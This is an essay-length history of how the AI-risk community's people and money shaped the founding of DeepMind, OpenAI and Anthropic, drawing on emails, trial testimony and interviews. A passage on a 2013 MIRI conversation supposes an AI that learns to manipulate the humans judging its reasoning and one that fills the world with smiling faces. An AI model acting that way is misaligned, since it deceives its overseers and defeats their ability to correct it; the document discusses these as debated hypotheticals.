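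Hassabis remembers that he, Legg and Suleyman knew nobody in California. They picked one billionaire who might understand them and spent most of a year preparing to meet him. Eventually they got invited to a conference he sponsored, with a party afterwards where hundreds of people would be pitching ideas. Hassabis had read that the billionaire had been a strong junior chess player, so he said nothing about DeepMind and instead offered a theory that chess is such a good game because the bishop and knight are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. The billionaire stopped to think about this and invited them back the next day for a proper half-hour pitch.

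The billionaire was Thiel, and the conference was the Singularity Summit of August 2010. Hassabis leaves out Yudkowsky's role. In Mallaby's version, as retold in Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Both versions could be true, because Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and chess could have won them the half-hour meeting. But Hassabis exaggerates when he says they had no contacts. Legg had been arguing with Yudkowsky online since at least 2008, and Legg's former boss, Goertzel, had been the Singularity Institute's research director. So although the founders knew no rich people in California, they knew people who did. A founder also has an obvious reason to say his own cleverness got him the meeting.

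### Who paid, and who stopped paying

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, made the first large investment in DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss that it paid $2 million for half the company, at a valuation of $4 million. Hagey gives the sum as $2.25 million. Either way, the firm put more into building AGI with this one investment than Thiel and his foundation gave the Singularity Institute and its successor in a decade.

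In Mallaby's account, the enthusiast for DeepMind at Founders Fund was Luke Nosek, a partner who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Nosek had pushed the firm to invest in Musk's SpaceX, and by 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. He liked founders who would only ever start one company and never give up on it, and he liked ideas that other investors thought foolish. So although the AI-risk network brought DeepMind's founders to Thiel, fear of AI does not seem to have been his reason for investing.

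Other investors followed. LittleSis, a public database of connections between powerful people, lists several of them, and other records add detail:

| Investor | Part in DeepMind | Link to Thiel or to AI-risk advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | First round, about $2 million, and smaller parts in later ones | Thiel funded the Singularity Institute |
| Jaan Tallinn | Second and third rounds, ending with about 1 per cent; a director | Donor to the Singularity Institute |
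| Elon Musk | A small stake | Friend of Thiel |
| Scott Banister | Shareholder | Early PayPal investor |
| David Gammon | Shareholder, adviser and, for a time, a director | None known |
| Horizons Ventures | Shareholder | None known |

Tallinn took no part in the first round, though people often name him alongside Thiel as a founding investor. His motive also differed from Thiel's. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes him as saying that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". That is a reason to invest in a company that would get its money anyway, because a worried investor then takes the place of an indifferent one, but it is no reason to rescue a company that nobody else will fund. If Thiel had refused in 2010, Tallinn would have stayed out as well if he had followed this principle, though he might have invested anyway if he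 liked the founder. By 2023 he thought that his investments had failed to make AI safer.

As the company grew, Founders Fund became less willing to invest. Its partners asked Hassabis what the product would be. He thought the question missed the point, since AGI would change every product. Nosek, who attended the board meetings in London, kept promising that the firm would lead the next round. Mallaby told Ferriss that in the third round the firm backed out of leading at the last minute but still put in some money.

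According to LessWrong's *Book review*, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The two accounts agree if the third round was the last he joined. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone could have considered AGI mainstream in 2012. The firm's other investments support that doubt, since it joined a $15 million round that year for Vicarious, an American start-up with similar aims. The price and the lack of a product are more convincing reasons for Thiel to have stopped investing.

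DeepMind needed much more money by then. AlexNet's success in 2012 had started a competition to hire people who understood neural networks, and their salaries rose quickly. Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, and hated it, so he decided to sell the company.

Musk, who wanted to buy DeepMind himself, had drawn Google's attention to it by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The sale went through in January 2014 for about $650 million, so the network's money mattered for little more than three years. Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following ten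 years, several thousand times what Founders Fund had paid in the first round.

### If Thiel had never met them

Without the Summit, the founders could still have reached Thiel. Legg could have asked Yudkowsky or Goertzel to introduce them by email, and Founders Fund was open to unusual proposals. A message might have worked less well than a conversation about chess, but Nosek was looking for founders like Hassabis. At worst, missing the conference would probably have delayed them by some months.

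It is much harder to see how they would have reached him without any of the network. Hassabis had run a company before and had a remarkable record, so an unsolicited letter might have got an answer. But he believed very few people were worth approaching, so he spent most of a year preparing for one meeting, and the Summit was the only way he found to get it.

The best candidate to replace Thiel is David Gammon, a British investor. Mallaby writes that Gammon was the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor before Thiel. Gammon had unusual reasons, and described the search for AGI as "finding God's algorithm". IQ Capital lists DeepMind among the companies that his firm, Rockspring, invested in and advised, and Cambridge Angels' *David Gammon* adds that he served a term as a non-executive director. He has also chaired a games company, Frontier Developments, so Hassabis may have met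 him through the games business rather than through anyone worried about AI.

Gammon's involvement shows that at least one investor outside the network would consider funding AGI in 2010. But he was only close to investing when Hassabis went to California, and his family-owned firm, which backs young companies, might have paid for only a handful of researchers for a year, whereas Founders Fund paid for a laboratory. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, is weaker evidence, because later investors can rely on the judgment of earlier ones. Its investment shows that DeepMind could attract outsiders once it had a rich American backer, but not that outsiders would have invested first.

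Two other AGI projects indicate how scarce such money was. In October, two months after the Summit, Goertzel's blog post *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress on his own design. His answer had hardly changed in five years, and his company could still pay for only a small amount of the work. Goertzel had better connections in the network than Hassabis did, so connections alone were clearly not enough. Thiel's firm had chosen Hassabis over someone Thiel's circle had known for years, probably because Hassabis was far more persuasive and had a neuroscientist's plan that investors could follow.

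Vicarious did raise a large sum, but *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a LessWrong post, lists its backers as Founders Fund and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who later funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. So even in 2012, the best-funded American company of this kind took money from Thiel's firm and a donor close to effective altruism. These are only two cases, and other start-ups may have raised money by keeping quiet about AGI, but both cases fit Hassabis's memory that ordinary investors were not interested.

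The shortage had ended by late 2013, when Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind. Part of what they wanted was work that Thiel's money had paid for, including a program, shown that December, that had taught itself to play Atari games. But AlexNet, which Hinton's laboratory in Toronto developed independently of DeepMind, would have made large companies compete for AI researchers anyway. If Hassabis and Legg had stayed at their university and kept trying to raise money, they could probably have raised a substantial amount in 2013.

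That suggests the company would have started up to about three years later, with a real chance that it would never have existed. By 2013 Google might have hired both men instead. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if that had been possible, so he cared much more about the goal than about owning a firm. As Google employees, the two could have done much of the same research, but they would have had no company to sell and no terms of sale to negotiate.

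DeepMind would also have been weaker if it had been founded in 2013. Hassabis told an audience in London that he had expected to have the field to himself for "four or five years". In that time DeepMind could hire brilliant people whom American companies were overlooking. Three years later, it would have been bidding against Google for them. Counting only the years of delay therefore understates the effect of the early money.

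### Why DeepMind stayed in London

At the London event Ahmed reports, Hassabis gave three reasons for staying. He knew Britain had the talent, "a bit of an underdog" in him wanted to prove the country could do this, and he thought people from a small part of California should not be the only ones building a technology that would affect everyone. The talent had practical value from the start. The third reason sounds more like the thinking of a man whose company has already succeeded, and Hassabis was speaking in 2026 as the head of a large London laboratory.

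The network's investors preferred California. When Hassabis told Founders Fund that he would not move there, its partners reacted, in Mallaby's words to Ferriss, as if London were "off the map". Nosek saved the deal by offering to fly over for board meetings. The firm accepted London because it wanted Hassabis, and Google later accepted it too. Gammon was British and would have had no reason to object. The network made a well-funded company in London possible, though it had no wish to put one there, and Hassabis would have stayed in London with any investor who let him.

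Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had formed their team before they met Thiel, and nobody from the AI-risk network chose them to run DeepMind or replaced them. Legg is the only one of the three whose ideas owed much to the network.

### Legg's own answer

Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for AI safety or for AI capabilities. Legg said he didn't know and that it was hard to judge. On the safety side, he pointed out that DeepMind was the first AGI company and had always had a safety group, which he thought had lent the subject some credibility. But hiring for the group had been very difficult. The first person to join, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work only part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career.

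Patel then asked Legg about the critics' charge that people who had started labs to advance safety might have advanced capabilities far more. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg said, but he immediately qualified this. He said that ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet became famous for classifying, had drawn a great deal of investment into the field, and DeepMind had nothing to do with it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had changed some people's minds. But the research community was much larger than one company, he said, and scientists about to publish often found that somebody else had nearly the same result. He thought that DeepMind might have sped things up a bit, and that much of its work would have happened before long anyway.

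This is Merton's theory of multiple discovery, and the man applying it here has an interest in its being true. The theory fits DeepMind's ideas better than its projects. Legg also told Patel that DeepMind could take on more ambitious work, with bigger teams, than academic groups could. A rival with the same idea could not have copied such a project without the same money and people, and in 2011 hardly anyone else had been able to raise money for AGI.

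His memory of the first safety hire also helps answer the question he found so hard, at least for the early years. While Founders Fund was paying for DeepMind, the company had many people making AI more capable and struggled to find even one to work on safety. Legg hoped to lend safety credibility, but that credibility took years to build, and it also made AGI respectable for people who just wanted to build it.

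## Was OpenAI founded out of fear of AI or rivalry with Google?

Much more of the founders' private reasoning survives for OpenAI than for DeepMind, because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman put many of their emails from 2015 onwards into the public record. In 2026 both men testified that they had started the lab because they feared what AGI might do and did not want Google, which had owned DeepMind since January 2014, to build it first. The people who spread fear of AI had a large part in creating OpenAI if that fear was the founders' main motive. But if the founders mainly wanted to beat Google, they might have started a similar lab without ever reading Bostrom.

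### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, seems to have contributed a good deal to Musk's worry about AI. He visited Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2012. According to profiles published years later, Musk said that settling Mars was the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his own work on superintelligence was. Musk said people would need Mars as a refuge if AI turned on them, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there. The dialogue may have been embellished, but Musk did take a small stake in DeepMind.

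Musk had heard a version of the warning two years before *Superintelligence* appeared, from a man who was building AGI. Bostrom's book gave him a fuller argument. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat".

"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk testified in court, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Page, Google's co-founder, meant someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and said Page had predicted a utopia and did not take the risks seriously.

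The dates don't fit this explanation well. The New York Times placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, by which time Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to his plan in writing. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, which would mean the insult led to nothing for two years. The two men were friends who argued about AI more than once, so Musk may have merged several quarrels into one. The quarrels probably made him distrust Google, but the surviving emails suggest the lab was not his idea.

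### What Altman wrote before he had a lab

Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory as an undergraduate, and in 2014, as he took over the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), he published a short blog post called "AI". In *AI (2014)*, a discussion that bjornroberg started, readers picked out a line about ability rather than danger: chess computers have no intuition and just search a gigantic number of possibilities.

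A year later, Altman wrote two essays, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could clear people away without ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people need. He also warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". These are largely Bostrom's arguments, and Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Three of the seven people he thanked for reading drafts had links to the AI-risk network: Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

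Altman wanted regulation under which governments would monitor companies nearing superhuman AI, require safeguards such as keeping the most advanced work on computers with no network connection, and fund groups that followed the rules. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first superhuman AI. Bostrom had also stressed the first project's advantage, but Altman left out Bostrom's warning that a race would undermine safety.

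In a footnote, Altman wrote that neural networks had done better than he expected, citing programs that beat people at video games the programs had never seen. DeepMind had built the best-known of these, so its results probably helped convince him that the danger was getting closer.

### The email of 25 May 2015

About three months later, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails published the court copy of his message in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, who would get "startup-like compensation" while a nonprofit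 held the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman would have asked about stopping AI only if he thought it was dangerous. But fear alone was not a reason to start a lab, and could as easily have led him back to regulation. To conclude that his own group should build AI because nobody could stop it, he also had to believe that Google was a bad choice to build it and that his group would be a better one. He argued for neither belief, perhaps because Musk already distrusted Google.

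Altman also did not ask in this email whether a new competitor would make AGI arrive sooner. Critics of the advocates later made this gap in his reasoning their main complaint about OpenAI.

The email was also a pitch to a billionaire who had recently given $10 million to AI safety, so Altman had a reason to start with the danger. But he had said the same things in public before he had a lab to promote. Most likely he believed them. Fear of AI probably made him care who built AGI, and distrust of Google led him to plan a lab.

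In his fuller proposal of 24 June, Altman still wanted regulation but now put the lab first. The mission, he wrote in an email that Tech Emails has also published, would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide hard cases about how to use the technology, and he suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He wanted to hold back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

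In the same email he mentioned that Thiel was "very involved" at YC. Thiel's firm had made the first large investment in DeepMind, so Thiel could have told Altman a lot about the company and how Google came to own it. The emails between Altman and Musk do not record what Thiel said, and we can only guess how much he influenced the decision. By the autumn he was on the list of donors.

### Hiring against Google

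Altman's organiser was Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. By the founders' accounts, Altman gathered Brockman, Musk, Sutskever and several other researchers for a dinner that summer, where they discussed whether it was too late to start a lab that could compete with Google's.

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*. It names Sutskever as research director and describes AGI as something that should be "owned by the world". The draft mentions existential risk once, in brackets next to job losses, and does not mention Google. Brockman told Musk that he wanted to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. Five months earlier, Altman and Musk had privately agreed to build the first AGI.

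Musk later told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Many of the researchers the founders wanted worked for Google or had friends there, so attacking Google would have hurt recruiting. The public statements are therefore poor evidence of why they founded OpenAI.

OpenAI also competed with DeepMind for staff. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. This was hearsay, but Altman responded by proposing to raise everyone's pay. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

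According to an email Brockman sent the following February, the first offers were $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, the lab added $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers. Founding staff also got 0.25% of YC's stock, which Brockman valued at roughly $260,000. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. So at least some of the founders gave up a lot of money, and DeepMind's counteroffers don't seem to have worked. Altman thought this was because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He may be right, but researchers also like working with brilliant friends and publishing what they find, and pay records don't show how much those motives mattered compared with fear of AI.

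### Losing control to a machine or to a man

OpenAI's founders wrote much more often about somebody controlling a superintelligence than about Bostrom's main fear, that nobody would be able to. When the journalist Steven Levy interviewed them at the launch, Altman said that everybody should have access to AI and that nothing should be "a million times more powerful than any human", as Elektor quoted him in *OpenAI*. He expected many AIs to keep any bad one in check, but said that nothing could counteract a single AI if it went "off the rails" or "Dr. Evil" got hold of it.

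Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander attacked this plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute reprinted. He imagined a world that tries to stop one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building a bomb, and soon blows itself up. Alexander argued that Altman was worrying about the wrong thing, because if Dr. Evil could make a superintelligence do what he wanted, somebody would have solved the control problem, which was more than anyone should expect.

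The criticism reached the founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the essay and warned him that openness might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised the objection that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He proposed becoming less open as AGI got closer, but said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

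Sutskever had understood the argument, so the founders knew what they meant when they used the language of AI risk. But three weeks after publicly calling openness a safeguard, they were privately treating it as something to drop later, and partly as a way to hire people.

Musk repeatedly brought up Hassabis and DeepMind in his messages. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering and lamented that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

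In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, and Musk asked for majority ownership and to be chief executive. In a September email titled "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis could create one, so they said it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They were almost as unsure of Altman's motives after nearly two years of working with him, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

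Rivalry and fear are hard to separate here. A person who believes the first AGI will rule the world has good reason to fear any rival who might build it. The same belief makes building it very attractive to someone ambitious.

### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying a charity. After three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk promised to appeal, according to Axios's *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. The jury did not rule on whether anyone had broken a promise or on why the founders had started the lab.

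Some of the testimony matches the emails. Musk recalled that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman told the court that part of the reason for OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

Other parts of Musk's testimony do not match the documents from 2015. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports that he claimed to have come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. He may well have thought of the name, since Brockman was still asking him for suggestions in late November 2015. But Altman proposed the project in May, unless the two had already discussed it, and Brockman's draft lists nine donors. Musk also testified that he had deliberately chosen not to make OpenAI a for-profit company. Yet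 on 20 November 2015 he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about his emails on this, as PBS reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*.

Each side attacked the other's honesty. Savitt suggested that Musk had changed his sworn account of what he read in a 2018 term sheet, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Axios's *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever and other former colleagues against Altman, who had told the court that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children.

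Both Musk and Altman, though, had an interest in saying that OpenAI began with good intentions. Musk needed the court to believe that it had begun as a charity for humanity, because otherwise nobody could have betrayed that mission, and Altman needed to show that he had served it all along. Neither gained anything by saying that the founders had wanted to beat Google or to be important, so their agreement is weak evidence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once funded, believed neither of them and told Axios that they were driven by power.

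The emails are also imperfect evidence, because lawyers chose which to file and OpenAI (2024) published its own selection under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. But the people writing them in 2015 weren't trying to win a lawsuit, so an email from that year deserves more trust than testimony from 2026 that contradicts it.

### Taking away one cause at a time

Suppose first that DeepMind had never existed. Google would still have had Google Brain, where Sutskever worked, and Altman named Google but not DeepMind in his May 2015 email. He was also setting up YC Research, a nonprofit for long-term research, and might have wanted an AI group in it anyway. But Google Brain did not present itself as an AGI project, and the founders would have had nobody to portray as a future dictator. Musk would not have had the conversation about Mars or a company to obsess over. YC might still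 have started a modest lab, but a billion-dollar challenge to Google in 2015 would have been unlikely.

If DeepMind had existed but nobody had made the case for existential risk to OpenAI's founders, whether through *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference or otherwise, Altman would still have noticed that neural networks were improving. As an investor, he would probably have backed companies that used them, but he would have had little reason to ask whether humanity could stop AI or to want a nonprofit to own it. A start-up that hoped to compete with Google would have needed something to sell, and would have found it harder to persuade researchers to turn down Google's money for the sake of doing the right thing.

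Some fear of AI would have existed without the advocates, because it predates them. Musk explained the danger to the jury by referring to *The Terminator*, a film from 1984. But seeing the film was not enough to make people start AI labs. Altman took his arguments in early 2015 from Bostrom, and people from the network read his drafts. Without Bostrom and the network, a new AI company might still have appeared in San Francisco around 2015, but it probably would not have been a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI.

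OpenAI depended less on Musk than on either of these. Brockman's draft listed Musk as an adviser and as one of nine donors, alongside Altman, Brockman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, YC's Jessica Livingston, Amazon, Infosys and YC. Together they had committed more than $100 million. The draft does not list individual amounts, but if Musk had committed half, the others had still committed more than $50 million. The ten founding staff would have cost less than $2 million a year at the first salaries. Computers cost more, but when Sutskever asked in July 2017 for about eight times as many graphics chips, he estimated they would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run for a year.

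Musk thought announcing $100 million in funding would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He ultimately gave about $38 million. In March 2024, OpenAI said that other donors had given its nonprofit more than $90 million. OpenAI has an incentive to play down Musk's contribution, but judging by these figures, his money was probably replaceable.

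Musk's name and energy were harder to replace. Some of the other donors may have joined because he had. At the trial, he claimed that OpenAI owed its takeoff to his connections (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Sutskever did not commit until the day of the launch, when the lab had a billion-dollar pledge and Musk was ready to call anyone with doubts. Without Musk, Sutskever might have stayed at Google. OpenAI would then have been a smaller lab attached to YC, with Brockman, several good researchers and Altman's plan, but a weaker claim to be Google's rival.

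### The $30 million grant

OpenAI was already 15 months old in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of $30 million, paid over three years. Critics of effective altruism often mention the grant as if it had created the lab. If Karnofsky influenced the founding at all, it was as one of the people who commented on Altman's essays in early 2015.

The grant did buy him a seat on OpenAI's board. In his 2017 essay *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was a respected charity's endorsement of it as a safety project. That endorsement would have helped OpenAI hire people who cared about safety, including people who went on to make its models more capable.

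The trial makes the $30 million grant look more important than it did at the time. The grant was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, but it was almost as much as the $38 million that Musk, the most famous founder, actually gave. It was also available when Musk threatened in September 2017 to stop paying. Even so, OpenAI would probably not have collapsed without it. OpenAI had other donors and could have looked for investors sooner, in which case the grant may have postponed the turn to commercial money.

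Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that OpenAI had helped speed up AI, and that this was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said much of the point of the grant was to take part in the lab's early decisions, which made it "a completely different thing" from simply helping OpenAI grow. He did not name a decision that the seat had changed, and he had a personal stake in the lab's reputation and its successors. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and he has since joined Anthropic too, as 80,000 Hours notes in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

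One document suggests that Karnofsky used his position to try to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who was close to Musk, told Musk that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but Zilis was relaying what Altman said about Karnofsky, so the figure may be imprecise. OpenAI did remain a nonprofit that autumn, mainly because the founders could not agree on who would control a for-profit company. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board.

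## Did Anthropic depend on the community's people and money?

People often call Anthropic the clearest case of a lab that the AI-risk community created, because its founders and first investors both seem to have come from that community. The evidence is stronger for the founders than for the investors. Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had been talking about AI risk since at least 2011. When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, Amodei was already doing safety research there. According to Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who had listed the community's funding of the labs, Karnofsky was also sharing a house with Amodei and his sister Daniela. At the end of 2020, the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

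### What Amodei argued in 2013

On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, represented the institute. The other three were Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In its summary of the meeting, MIRI (2014) described these three as members of the effective altruism community.

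Amodei took part in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) as a critic. According to the edited transcript, Karnofsky opened by explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad.

Yudkowsky asked them to imagine an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. Its programmers have watched it work 10,000 times, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiling faces. The earlier tests gave no warning of this. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He said it would need a detailed model of what pleases people to make them smile at all, so it was odd to suppose that its goal would be so crude. He also suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world badly enough to fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary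 for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

Amodei then suggested that instead of writing human values into a machine, people could have the AI explain its output step by step and tell it whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky thought such a system would learn to manipulate the people judging it. But he conceded that the whole problem would be easier than he expected if people could make the inside of an AI readable, and Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky was not hopeful, because he thought AI researchers first find a method that works, then try to understand it, and if that proves hard, give up and use it anyway.

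Both of Amodei's ideas reappeared eight years later, when Anthropic announced its first funding and promised tools to make large models more interpretable and better ways to build human feedback into them. Amodei had also co-written the 2017 paper that became the basis of RLHF. The community gave him a set of problems and people to argue with, and he developed his own approach largely by disagreeing with MIRI, much as Legg had done before DeepMind.

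Before he had a job in AI, Amodei had also heard the argument that critics would later make against his company. He and Steinhardt were trying to make science more honest, and he recalled Yudkowsky saying that this might do harm by speeding up AI more than it sped up safety work. Yudkowsky answered only that he felt ambiguous about such things.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the conversation to show that Amodei was discussing the danger before he had an AI company to promote. The dates support this. But in the transcript, Amodei took the question seriously while doubting most of the particular disasters that Yudkowsky described. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's expectations would have had little reason to build the technology. Amodei thought that feedback and transparency might well work, and he needed sufficiently capable models to test them.

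### The quarrel at OpenAI

By July 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had been developing mathematical ideas for MIRI at the time of the 2013 meeting. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that month, quoted by Alexander, Amodei said the team also thought about how to get AI organisations to cooperate. Amodei, who would co-found Anthropic within four years, expected more such organisations to appear once people saw how powerful AI was. He wondered whether the newcomers would cooperate too, and said, "My hope is that we can."

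Also in 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander thinks that this and similar incidents turned Amodei against Brockman and split the company into a safety faction and a business faction, and that the business faction usually won.

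Hedley was recalling a dispute from nine years earlier, and he worked for one side. Brockman's questions were also reasonable for an executive whose nonprofit was short of money. Still, the story is consistent with the 2015 emails, in which OpenAI's founders wrote far more about beating Google than about cooperating with it.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes a second quarrel, with Altman. Amodei and others told individual board members that Altman had let dissenters believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. They thought this way of running an AI lab might one day be catastrophic. Hao adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. Amodei first suggested a new company to Jared Kaplan, then to Daniela and a small group of others, and they concluded that they had to leave soon. Their research implied that the best models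 would need ever more computing power, so the longer they waited, the more it would cost to catch up. One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but did not say which parts of her account of the departure were wrong.

Amodei's group distrusted their boss, as people who leave companies in any industry often do, but they also thought he might destroy the world. That fear explains why they started a rival lab when they could have taken comfortable jobs elsewhere.

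### Who had ties and who did not

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the Amodeis. Other records confirm ties to the AI-risk network for three of the eight people usually named as co-founders. Dario Amodei had been part of its discussions for a decade. Daniela Amodei had married Karnofsky. Chris Olah had appeared at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2012, although that is not a link to effective altruism.

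Accounts of the founding mention the other five's ties to Amodei and his research, but no ties to effective altruism or LessWrong. Kaplan, a physicist, was Amodei's friend from graduate school and former roommate. Jack Clark, once a technology journalist, ran policy at OpenAI. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann had worked with Amodei on large language models. All five may have read *Superintelligence*, and Hao says that the people who left OpenAI were loyal to Amodei's views on safety. But most of the five seem to have learned about those views at work, through him.

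The community's influence on the founding team therefore depended heavily on one man, which makes it easier to imagine the team without that influence. If Amodei had never met Karnofsky, Kaplan would still have been a physicist with a friend in AI and Brown would still have been an engineer at OpenAI, but they would have had no obvious leader for a walkout over safety.

Anthropic's ties to the community grew closer after its founding. Muehlhauser sat on its board for a time and Karnofsky now works there, so three of the five people in the 2013 conversation have held formal roles at the company.

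### The first $704 million

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Jaan Tallinn led the first round. Anthropic named the other investors as Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker close to effective altruism; James McClave; and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ellen says Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

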